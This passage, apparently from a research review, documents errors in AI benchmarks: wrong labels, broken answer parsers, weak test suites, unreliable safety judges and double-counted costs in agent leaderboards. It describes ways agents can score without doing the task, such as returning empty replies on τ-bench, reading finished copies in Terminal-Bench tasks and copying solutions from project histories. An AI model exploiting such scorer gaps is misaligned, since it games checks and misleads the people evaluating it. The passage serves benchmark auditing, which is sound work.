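The SycophancyEval error has the opposite effect, inflating the measured rate of sycophancy. The benchmark asks trivia questions, adds a remark such as "I think the answer is X", and labels any wrong reply sycophantic. When one user suggested Keanu Reeves as the answer to a question about the band Dogstar, the model replied "Will-Smith", which counted as sycophantic even though it didn't match the suggestion. If the model changes its answer to match a correct suggestion, the label is "not sycophantic". The small model in this test got 44 of 50 questions wrong without a suggested answer, so most of its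 123 "sycophantic" replies out of 150 were ordinary mistakes. Guo and colleagues compared each reply with the model's answer to the same question without an opinion and found that only 15 had moved towards the user's suggestion. This lowered the sycophancy rate from 82% to 10%, or to 27% when counting only the 56 items on which such a move was possible. The gap would be smaller for a model that answered more questions correctly.

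In six of the eight defects, the labels follow the benchmarks' own rules, so these are not bookkeeping errors. The MACHIAVELLI labels, for example, matched their stored annotations on all 1,100 items. The other two defects look more like mistakes, because the judges contradicted their own criteria. In the feedback test, the judge recorded "no criticism" 30 times, but in 15 of those cases the model named a fallacy or flaw in the first sentence of its reply. In AbstentionBench, the judge often marked a reply as hiding uncertainty when it openly said that no scientific consensus existed.

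Some of the plainest errors are outside the eight. One benchmark asks a model to write workplace scenes and records whether the man or the woman comes across as more competent. The scoring program searched for the text "MALE_MORE", which also occurs inside "FEMALE_MORE", so it recorded the wrong direction in 65 of the 79 scenes where there was a gap in competence. Guo and colleagues left this benchmark off their list because its yes-or-no label records only whether there is a gap. Anyone who used it to report which sex the model favoured would have had the result backwards. In part of ConfAIde, a privacy test, the scoring rule counts a leak whenever the model mentions a character who is not supposed to know a secret. In 59 of the 112 cases it flagged, the model had mentioned the character only to say that they did not know the secret.

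Guo and colleagues took these benchmarks from a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in which AI agents searched for ways to reduce alignment failures. Some of the defects may therefore be in the adapted versions and not in the originals. The agents could optimise against all four benchmarks that had a faulty rule or judge. On the SycophancyEval answer test, teaching a model more trivia would have counted as making it less sycophantic.

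### Vulnerabilities that don't work

Some safety labels can be checked almost as conclusively as a mathematics answer. OpenAI built EVMbench with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec to measure how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents it partly as a way to track emerging cyber risks, so it tests a dangerous capability rather than a model's conduct. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the answer key listed 120 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits when the benchmark launched in February 2026.

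Twelve days later OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reported that at least four of the "high severity" vulnerabilities could not be exploited. One supposed attack steals a deposit by pushing a subtraction below zero, so that the result wraps round to a huge number. But the contract uses a version of its programming language that blocks this by default, so the transaction fails. Another is supposed to let a user cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the second fails a check for it. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, but its objections are specific enough for any competent programmer to test.

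The four bad entries are 3.3% of the 120, which is a minimum because OpenZeppelin checked only audits dated after August 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 code repositories predate that month, so the four bad entries probably came from a very small group, where the error rate could be much higher. That rate may not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because all four entries concern Tempo, a payments blockchain, and OpenAI describes the Tempo material as an addition to the public audit competitions that supplied most of the key.

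In the detection part of the test, an agent earns credit for each listed vulnerability it reports. Reporting a false entry therefore earns more credit than correctly ignoring it, and no penalty for false alarms offsets this. OpenZeppelin argues that four such entries are enough to reorder a leaderboard. That is plausible, since Peng and colleagues found that differences of 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points could move an agent several places. However, OpenZeppelin did not publish re-scored results.

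Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* mentions an "answer key" for each task, which the developers included to verify that the benchmark is solvable. This check should expose a listed vulnerability that cannot be exploited when the task requires an agent to carry out the attack. It helps less in detection tasks, where a judge only compares the agent's report with the list of vulnerabilities.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Its announcement still has the launch date but now lists 117 vulnerabilities, three fewer than before, and a best exploit score of 71.0%, where Peng and colleagues recorded 72.2%. OpenAI gives no reason for either change. OpenZeppelin disputed four entries, so it is unclear from the counts whether the review prompted the revision. Without an erratum, a reader who finds both scores cannot tell which labels changed.

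### Label noise in safety datasets

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest measurement of wrong safety labels, covering 11 datasets of online comments and chatbot conversations. An algorithm compared each text's label with the labels of the most similar texts and flagged it if they disagreed. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's Harmless dataset. Developers can use such datasets to train models to be harmless, so these error rates carry over only loosely to tests that rank finished models.

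Zhu and colleagues' own processing probably caused part of the two highest error rates. Each record in the Harmless dataset contains two conversations and a note of which is less harmful. They split the pairs and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even though both might be harmful. For Anthropic's Red-Team dataset, where the error rate was 12.4%, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. For example, they labelled as harmful an exchange in which a user says "I just need help coming up with a plan" and the assistant asks what kind of help. Without these two datasets, the average error rate is 4.5%.

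A human check suggests that the algorithm also missed many wrong labels. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments from the toxicity dataset, and rejected the original label on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones. Since the algorithm had flagged only 4.8% of the dataset, these rates imply that the reviewers would dispute about 20% of all labels, and that the algorithm would have found roughly a tenth of those. Zhu and colleagues report that it detected 69% of the errors, but that figure applies only to a sample in which half the comments were flagged.

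*ATBench*, by contrast, changed only 0.5% of its safe-or-unsafe verdicts before release, four from unsafe to safe and one the other way. The reviewers, who belonged to the team that built the benchmark, started from the existing labels and changed one only when the record did not adequately support it. This procedure should catch plain mistakes and leave most arguable labels alone, whereas fresh reviewers applying their own standard will dispute both. Labels from an automated judge can be noisier still. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) flags 36.5% of 218,901 judge-labelled refusals as probably not refusals.

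### Disagreement and plain mistakes

Much of the 20% in the toxicity dataset probably reflects honest disagreement rather than labelling mistakes. The original data gives the share of annotators who called each comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues converted this share into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off of 0.3. A comment that four people in ten find toxic is therefore labelled "harmful", and a new reviewer who agrees with the other six will record that label as an error.

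HarmBench includes individual votes from three human judges for some of its responses. Of the 578 such responses that Guo and colleagues used, the judges agreed on 465 and split on 113, or 20%. Agreement between pairs of judges was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jev, using HarmBench's own scoring instructions, differed from the majority on 53 responses, and the human judges had also split on 33 of those. An automated search for suspect labels will therefore turn up many cases that have no agreed answer. The same pattern appears in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), where a human annotator matched 93 of 100 randomly chosen automated labels but only 15 of 25 from the hardest categories.

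A label is more clearly a mistake if it contradicts the text or the written criterion. In the conversation dataset BeaverTails, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant's reply that there is no legal way to do so is labeled "unsafe". Preference benchmarks test whether a model picks the better of two replies. Land and Bikel found that the flagged safety items in one such benchmark were a mixture of false reference answers and pairs in which both replies were poor.

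Plain rule errors appear to be less common than doubtful verdicts by judges or annotators. Excluding Open-Prompt-Injection and the HarmBench votes, the audit by Guo and colleagues covers 169 items. The reader traced 6 of them to a faulty rule or program and 46 to a doubtful verdict, and judged another 42 borderline. The 46 reflect one reader's judgement, and a second reader might well call some of them borderline.

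The two problems also need different remedies. A mistaken label should be corrected. If people disagree for good reasons, replacing the label with the majority verdict hides the minority view. Yu and colleagues argue that systematic disagreement between demographic groups is useful information about whose values a benchmark reflects. Publishing the individual votes would preserve that information, but collecting them is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate the cost of ten annotations per comment at roughly two million dollars for the dataset of online comments.

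### Upkeep and unaudited benchmarks

Even a known mistake stays in a benchmark until someone releases a new version. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed use fixed data. Fixed data keeps scores comparable over time but also preserves wrong labels. They recommend recording the exact version of every prompt, judge and scoring rubric, and giving outsiders a way to contribute. AIR-Bench, which they examined in detail, had plans to update its risk categories but no channel yet for community input.

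The BenchRisk project rates how far people can rely on benchmarks. Its paper, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 precautions, based on the documentation of 26 benchmarks. Each problem starts with a risk equal to its severity, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce that risk. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access makes this problem 70% less likely, which lowers the risk to 0.24 and earns 0.56 points.

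TruthfulQA (a test of common falsehoods), BBQ (social bias) and MACHIAVELLI all scored 0 out of 100 on longevity, which measures how well a benchmark stays reliable over time. These scores mainly reflect that the test data is public, so developers can train on it, and are not evidence that the labels are wrong. The ratings are also uncertain. When five of the project's authors scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions, and McGregor and colleagues attributed most of the differences to reviewer error or subjective judgement.

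Keeping a benchmark private keeps models from training on it, but then only its owner, or auditors the owner admits, can check it for wrong labels. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that withholds its judge, scored 75 for longevity. OpenZeppelin could check EVMbench, and Guo and colleagues could check SycophancyEval, only because the data was open.

Most safety benchmarks have probably never had an outside audit of their labels. The 24 benchmarks that Guo and colleagues' reader covered come from about 20 projects. Adding EVMbench, ATBench, AIR-Bench, PolicyGuardBench and the collections that Zhu and colleagues searched brings the total to around 30. Even if all 30 were among the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, about 180 would be without one, though other audits may exist. Coverage of the 30 is also thin. The reader examined nine items from StrongREJECT, three from RAGTruth and two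 from PrivacyLens.

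## Errors in scoring code, test suites and automated judges

A benchmark with an accurate answer key can still give wrong results if the scorer misreads the model's output. Most benchmarks use one of three kinds of scorer. An answer parser picks the final answer out of a reply and compares it with the key. A test suite runs model-written code or inspects what an agent has changed on a computer. A judge reads the output and gives a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Nearly all the evidence on parsers and test suites comes from tests of general ability, but researchers have tested judges directly on safety outputs.

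Scoring code, test suites and automated judges can all mark correct responses as wrong or wrong responses as correct, and the effect on a safety score depends on the test. A model looks less safe than it is if the scorer misses refusals in a refusal test, or counts failed attempts as successes in a test of hacking ability.

### Answer parsers

A parser searches the reply for the stated answer, converts it to a standard form and checks whether it matches the answer key. It fails a correct reply if it looks in the wrong place or doesn't recognise an equivalent way of writing the answer, and it can pass a wrong reply if it accepts a match anywhere in the text.

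The best-documented cases come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a now-closed ranking of openly available models run by the AI company Hugging Face. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in the model's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs for running the same test. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer. Stanford's HELM let the model produce its most likely next word, so a model lost the mark if it gave some other word a higher probability than all four letters. The leaderboard used the EleutherAI harness, which compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

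On MMLU, LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the harness. Falcon 40B's score fell much less with the harness, which moved it from third place among the eight models to first. GPT-NeoX 20B scored 26.2% with the original code, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 33.3% with the harness. Each program may have applied its own rule correctly, so this was not clearly a bookkeeping error. The mistake was to treat the three results as comparable because they were all called "MMLU". Volunteers later changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began retesting all the models.

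A simpler fault turned up later that year in the scoring of DROP, a reading test in which many answers are numbers. Its main score measures how many words a reply shares with the stored answer, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes how the scorer converted numbers to decimals, turning 10 into 10.0, but skipped any number directly before a line break. If a model answered "10" and then started a new line, the scorer compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match.

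The program also ended each reply at the first full stop. This cut 12.25 to 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. Some models answered correctly but then began to write another passage, imitating the examples in the prompt, and the extra words before the first full stop lowered their scores.

Re-scoring the stored replies could fix only some of the errors. When the team cut each reply at its first line break and scored it again, the new scores correlated well with the models' scores on other tests. But re-scoring could not restore the missing digits of 12.25, because the model had been stopped before writing them. Hugging Face estimated that more than half of the examples needed to be rerun. The leaderboard's last full update had taken eight years of GPU time, so the team removed DROP instead. The harness had closely followed DROP's official code and reproduced its faults.

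The largest correction came in February 2025 and concerned MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. The leaderboard required every reply to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer, and showed each model five examples. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the old parser often found no answer when a model worded that sentence differently or put the answer in a box. It also misread intervals and matrices, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

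Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models with a new parser, Math-Verify. Scores rose by an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek models nearly tripled, mainly because those models usually box their answers, and scores for Qwen models more than doubled. The top 20 on the mathematics test changed completely. On the overall leaderboard, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. Models from one developer tend to format their answers alike, so a parser fault can lower the rank of a whole model family.

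Not all of this gain comes from correcting bookkeeping errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply that ignores a stated format as a genuine failure. On that view, a model that boxed its answer instead of using the fixed sentence deserved to lose the mark, but one that used the sentence and wrote an equivalent fraction should have kept it. Hugging Face gives no separate figures for the two cases. A more generous parser can also make new mistakes. In the company's table of replies that the old parser missed, one answer is a boxed 41 but the value listed for Math-Verify is 4, though this may just be a typo in the table.

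Scoring code can also produce wrong scores when the parser reads every answer correctly. The leaderboard rescaled MMLU-Pro scores so that random guessing would earn zero, but the calculation assumed that every question had ten options. The user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine, and the leaderboard team agreed. The effect was probably small. If those questions all had five options, random guessing would earn 11.7% instead of 10%, which is about 1.9 points instead of zero after rescaling.

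Parsers that search the whole reply for a matching string tend to be too lenient. τ-bench tests customer service agents for an airline and a retailer. For 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, it looks for text copied from its database, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass those tasks. The scorer that found "MALE_MORE" inside "FEMALE_MORE" in a test of gender bias had the same flaw.

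### Test suites

A test suite runs a series of checks on a piece of code or on the state in which an agent left a computer system. The work passes only if it passes every check. Incorrect work can pass if the checks are weak, and correct work can fail if they test for details that the task never mentioned.

SWE-bench shows both problems. A model is given a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The scorer then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that should pass both before and after. A short program reads the log to see which tests passed.

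In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches that had passed the existing tests. They had a language model write extra tests for each task, then ran these on both the AI system's patch and the human developer's. Two people reviewed the cases where the patches behaved differently. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing data in either of two columns. The existing test used data with gaps in both columns, so a patch that crashed when only one column had a gap still passed.

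The extra tests exposed weak test suites in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human engineers had screened, and in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Of the patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 of 584 (16%) were wrong in Verified and 170 of 599 (28%) were wrong in Lite.

The program that read the logs made errors on many more tasks. It parsed comments as test names and dropped names split across two lines. As a result, the stored list of tests that a patch had to pass was wrong for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and 164 of the 300 Lite tasks. Most of these errors did not change the verdict. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite, some of which the extra tests had also caught.

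Together, the two faults let 169 wrong patches pass in Verified and 176 in Lite. That is about four per ranked system, or 0.8 percentage points of its score on Verified and 1.3 on Lite. Removing them changed the rank of 11 of 45 systems on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite. Most changes were small, and no system on Lite moved more than three places. At the top of the Verified ranking, Amazon's agent lost seven patches and its closest rival, devlo, lost three, which turned a lead of 0.8 points into a tie at 53.6%.

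This method can find only tests that are too lenient, because it starts from patches that passed. It also needs at least one such patch for each task, a requirement that excluded 18% of the tasks in Verified and 25% of those in Lite.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI looked for the opposite fault in an audit of 138 hard tasks, and the findings led it to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. One suite imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description did not name, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task's description mentioned a single bug, but its tests checked three because the human developer had fixed all three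 at once. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this when it created Verified in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

Some of the solutions were also in models' training data, which was the company's other reason for retiring the benchmark and made the faulty tests more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests depended on a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that had not memorized details of the project would probably have failed. If such a model failed all of the flawed tasks, about 82 of the 500, it could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room to measure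 progress.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Its reviewers had judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, but some of those could still be passed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that the top score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if the best system passed all 482 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. Ganhotra's rounder figure of 30% broken gives a minimum of about 75.

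The tests for some of those tasks may have been too weak, and in others the system may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributed, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

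Organisations that kept using SWE-bench Verified did not all run the same set of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own machines. A system that passes 80% of those would score between 77.4% and 80.6% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 16 it passed.

### Agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks have to score more varied results than patches, so their scorers can fail in more ways. Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote a set of guidelines called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. In seven, the scorer could be wrong about whether an agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or could not pass even with it. The team chose the ten for their popularity and range, so the counts are only a rough guide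 to agent benchmarks in general. The table gives the clearest cases, along with CVE-Bench, which the team revised separately.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the 38% of tasks that are meant to be impossible | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
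| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Websites changed, so the scorer looks for page elements that no longer exist | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | For one type of attack, the scorer looks for a command in a log without confirming that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

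In τ-bench, an agent should refuse some requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. For these requests, the scorer checks only that the booking database stays the same, so an agent that returns empty replies scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The scorer applies this badly designed rule correctly, so the problem isn't a bookkeeping error.

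The OSWorld case is closer to a bookkeeping error, because the scorer rejects work that meets the task's description. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the benchmark's 46 Chrome tasks. Those 13 are 28% of the Chrome tasks, so an agent loses the full 28 points only if it would otherwise have solved all of them.

CVE-Bench is the only one of the five that measures a dangerous ability, and its scorer overstated how dangerous agents were. A separate fault gave agents credit for reaching a server through a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. The team noticed this fault because agents passed that check every time, which seemed implausible.

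Careful reviewers still miss such problems. OpenAI argues that newer models make them easier to find, because a model can inspect prompts, tests and patches in much more depth than was practical before. In 2026, an independent auditor tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Each task had already received an average of three hours of human review, and the benchmark's makers had also used an agent to look for ways to cheat. The auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task, and asked it to rate the tests from 1 to 5.

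Claude rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. The auditor confirmed problems in ten of them, or 11% of the benchmark, judged two to be false alarms, and lacked the expertise to assess the other three. In the lowest-rated task, an agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version. The tests check only the contents of the files, and the agent can read a folder that holds finished copies. In another task, the reference solution accepts internet addresses that the instructions rule out, and no test covers them. Most of these weaknesses would let wrong work pass, but the audit did not measure how often agents had benefited from them.

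### Judges

An automated judge usually receives a prompt, the model's response and a written criterion, and returns a label or a probability. It can miss harm in a response that looks innocent, or label a response as harmful when it only mentions a dangerous subject. Developers often report a judge's rate of agreement with people or with another judge, but a high rate can hide large errors.

For example, in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests. They scored its responses to 400 HarmBench prompts with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, then again with a judge based on a DeepSeek model.

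| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 | 338 |
| Total | 49 | 351 | 400 |

The judges agreed on 361 responses, or 90%. But of the 62 responses that Llama Guard called unsafe, the second judge called 26 (42%) safe. Overall agreement is high because both judges called most responses safe. A judge that called every response safe would still agree with Llama Guard 84.5% of the time. Agreement between the two judges is 0.59 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

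A judge's high agreement with the correct labels can hide large errors in the measured rate of harm, and this problem gets worse as harmful responses become rarer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge misses five of them but labels the rest correctly. It agrees with the correct labels 99.5% of the time but reports only half the true rate of harm. Safety testers should therefore report separately how many harmful responses a judge catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags.

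The choice of judge also affects how much safer the model appears after training. Llama Guard labeled 15.5% of responses unsafe, and the DeepSeek judge labeled 12.3% unsafe. Counting only responses that both judges labeled unsafe gives 9%, and counting those that either labeled unsafe gives 18.8%. Nobody checked the 400 responses against human labels, so it is unclear which figure is closest. Shen and colleagues also looked at 252 prompts for which Llama Guard had labeled the response unsafe before training and safe afterward. The DeepSeek judge also labeled the later response safe in 246 cases, but it confirmed the whole change in only 146, mostly because it had not labeled the earlier response unsafe.

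The paper's own figures do not quite match either. Its main results give the trained model an unsafe rate of 14.25% on HarmBench, also as judged by Llama Guard. That would be 57 of 400 responses, not 62. The difference may come from a second run of the model or an error in one of the tables.

Human labels allow a firmer test of automated judges. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined judges that refer uncertain cases to a stronger model and decide the rest themselves. It used WildGuardTest, a set of human-labelled responses, 267 of them labelled harmful. Jev, the commercial judge that Guo and colleagues used in their audit, confidently judged 30 of the 267 (11.2%) harmless and never confidently flagged a harmless response. When two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, referred the same share of cases, they confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4% of the harmful responses.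 Some of these misses may be disputes over the label, but the errors consistently made the tested model look safer.

Judges also make many of the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of Jev's 30 responses, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. Two judges can therefore agree and both be wrong, so the 325 responses that both passed in the HarmBench check could include more harmful ones.

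When Lee and colleagues had people label 200 responses from models in training, the labellers found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini, the model meant to give a second opinion, caught none of the ten, and even leading models caught at most one. GPT-4o mini was also worse than a coin toss at recognising refusals in the cases Jev found uncertain, where it was right only 27% to 37% of the time.

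A developer can reduce confident misses by sending more cases to a second judge, but that judge's workload rises quickly. When the team raised the confidence threshold for Jev to decide alone from 93% to 99%, its confident misses fell from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the share of all responses it passed on rose from 19% to 63%. The gain depends on how accurately the second judge scores those responses.

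Updating a judge raises a similar problem. A newer version of Jev gave the same verdict as the old one on 98.2% to 99.3% of items in each dataset, so scores from the two versions are roughly comparable. But the new version confidently missed 29 of the harmful responses, compared with 30 for the old version, and nearly all of the old version's blind spots remained.

### Maintaining scorers in Inspect Evals

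Scorers need maintenance as models, websites and software change. Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 70 benchmarks, adapted to run on testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. It covers general ability and includes AgentHarm, which tests whether agents agree to carry out harmful tasks, and Cybench, which tests hacking skills. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the collection's first eight months.

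Contributors must write unit tests that run any custom scorer on known examples and check the marks it gives. Reviewers also read run logs to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks, which should catch faults like the broken pages in OSWorld. Contributors then run leading models, compare the scores with published results, and investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common, often because benchmark authors do not publish the exact settings they used.

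This comparison catches large faults better than small ones. To save money, contributors often run only 10% to 20% of a benchmark, or as much as $100 will buy. On a random sample of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 50% will score more than five percentage points above or below that about a quarter of the time by chance. A real fault can also change a score by less than the five-point limit. The corrections to SWE-bench averaged about one point, and even the average gain from Math-Verify was slightly under five.

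A comparison with published results cannot reveal a fault that both scoring programs share. The harness for DROP matched the official code and produced the same wrong marks. Abbas and colleagues report finding faulty reference code and warn that a mistake in a shared repository could spread to everyone who uses it. They do not say how many of their fixes changed a score.

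## Errors in running, logging and regrading agent tests

In an agent test, a model works through a task in many steps, using tools and sometimes talking to a simulated user. A program called a scaffold supplies the tools, passes messages to and from the model, and decides when to stop. A scorer then checks the outcome, for example whether a booking database holds the right reservation. A fault in this software can change a score even when the answer key and scoring rule are correct, and the wrong score is usually hard to tell from a correct one. The most detailed evidence comes from two leaderboards that measure general ability, so it applies to safety tests only where they share the same design.

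### Where agent tests can go wrong unnoticed

A program scores a list of questions by comparing each reply once with a stored answer. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, points to four features of agent tests that leave more room for error. Many scorers run only when an episode (one attempt at one task) formally ends, so an agent that stops in an unexpected way may get no score, which the software usually records as a failure. Several layers of software may log the same model call, so the total cost a script calculates depends on which layers it adds up. Some scorers work out the correct final state by running a reference solution in the agent's environment, and those extra actions can end up in the agent's record. Developers also release new scoring code every few weeks while old scores stay on the leaderboard.

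Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a dropped connection or a crashed server. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of attempts because of such faults. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, failed calls to the model, cancellations and other errors spoiled 349 of 1,182 runs (30%). The team replaced these with new or continued runs.

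A leaderboard that doesn't separate out errors in running a test will count them against the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scorer marks an attempt as wrong when an agent exceeds a provider's request limit and its scaffold neither retries nor reports the error. If 27% of attempts were lost this way, an agent that would otherwise pass 60% of its tasks would score 44%.

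Timeouts are harder to classify. *Accelerate Bench* counts a timeout as the agent's failure, whereas *Benchmarks as Software* scores whatever the agent had finished, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. Either rule is defensible, but scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other.

A run can also finish normally but be labeled with the wrong model name. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, which hosts models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version the day it was released and kept the old name. Results recorded under that name before and after the switch therefore come from different models.

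### Model calls that HAL counted twice

Kapoor and colleagues run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models under different scaffolds on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They publish the cost of each run beside its accuracy and release the full logs. Liu recalculated parts of the leaderboard from those logs without running any agents.

For many runs, the published cost was twice the true cost. A scaffold often calls the model through a wrapper library, which then calls the provider's own software. HAL's logging tool recorded both calls with the same response and usage, and HAL's script added them together. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, and correct in 46. Over the 133 runs that Liu could check, the reported cost was 36.5% too high.

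*TAU-bench Airline*, HAL's page for a customer service test, lists the cost of running Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning on 50 tasks as $149.98, twice the true cost of $74.99. Readers could not have seen this error from the published table. The page lists the same model and scaffold without extra reasoning at $69.78. If that figure is correct, high reasoning raised the cost by 7%, but the table suggests that the cost more than doubled.

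HAL's cost error varied with the scaffold and the provider, so it could change the order of the rows, which doubling every cost would not. On the science coding benchmark SciCode, all ten runs of one scaffold had the correct cost, and most runs of the other two had about double. The error can reverse two rows only if their listed costs differ by less than a factor of two, and many differ by much more. For the same accuracy of 9.2%, *SciCode* lists o3 with a tool-calling scaffold at $111.11 and o4-mini with a simpler one at $1.74. Half the o3 cost is still about 32 times the o4-mini cost.

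Liu suggests printing the ratio of all logged usage to the usage of only the outermost calls. A ratio of exactly two would have revealed the error. HAL's team had removed redundant logging calls when preparing transcripts for a separate analysis, but not when calculating costs. Other logging tools have similar problems. Braintrust's *Nested LLM call counting discrepancy* describes a fault that made one model call appear as four.

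Cost is a secondary figure on HAL, but FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend, so a similar mistake there could change the safety ranking.

### Episodes that the scorer skipped

HAL's airline test comes from τ-bench, where an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. HAL ran the test with Tool-Calling, a scaffold that suits this benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling across the nine models that ran under both.

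Much of that gap came from the way the Generalist ended its conversations. The τ-bench scorer runs only when the agent calls a closing tool, such as one that transfers the user to a human, or when the simulated user replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through the task, sends the user one closing message and exits. Unless it had already transferred the user, the stop signal usually didn't come, so the scorer didn't run and HAL recorded a score of zero. The scorer ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

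Liu scored the missing episodes by replaying the agent's recorded actions in the benchmark's own environment and applying the benchmark's scoring rule. This raised the Generalist's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed the gap between the scaffolds.

| Model | Tool-Calling, every episode scored | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every episode scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
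| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
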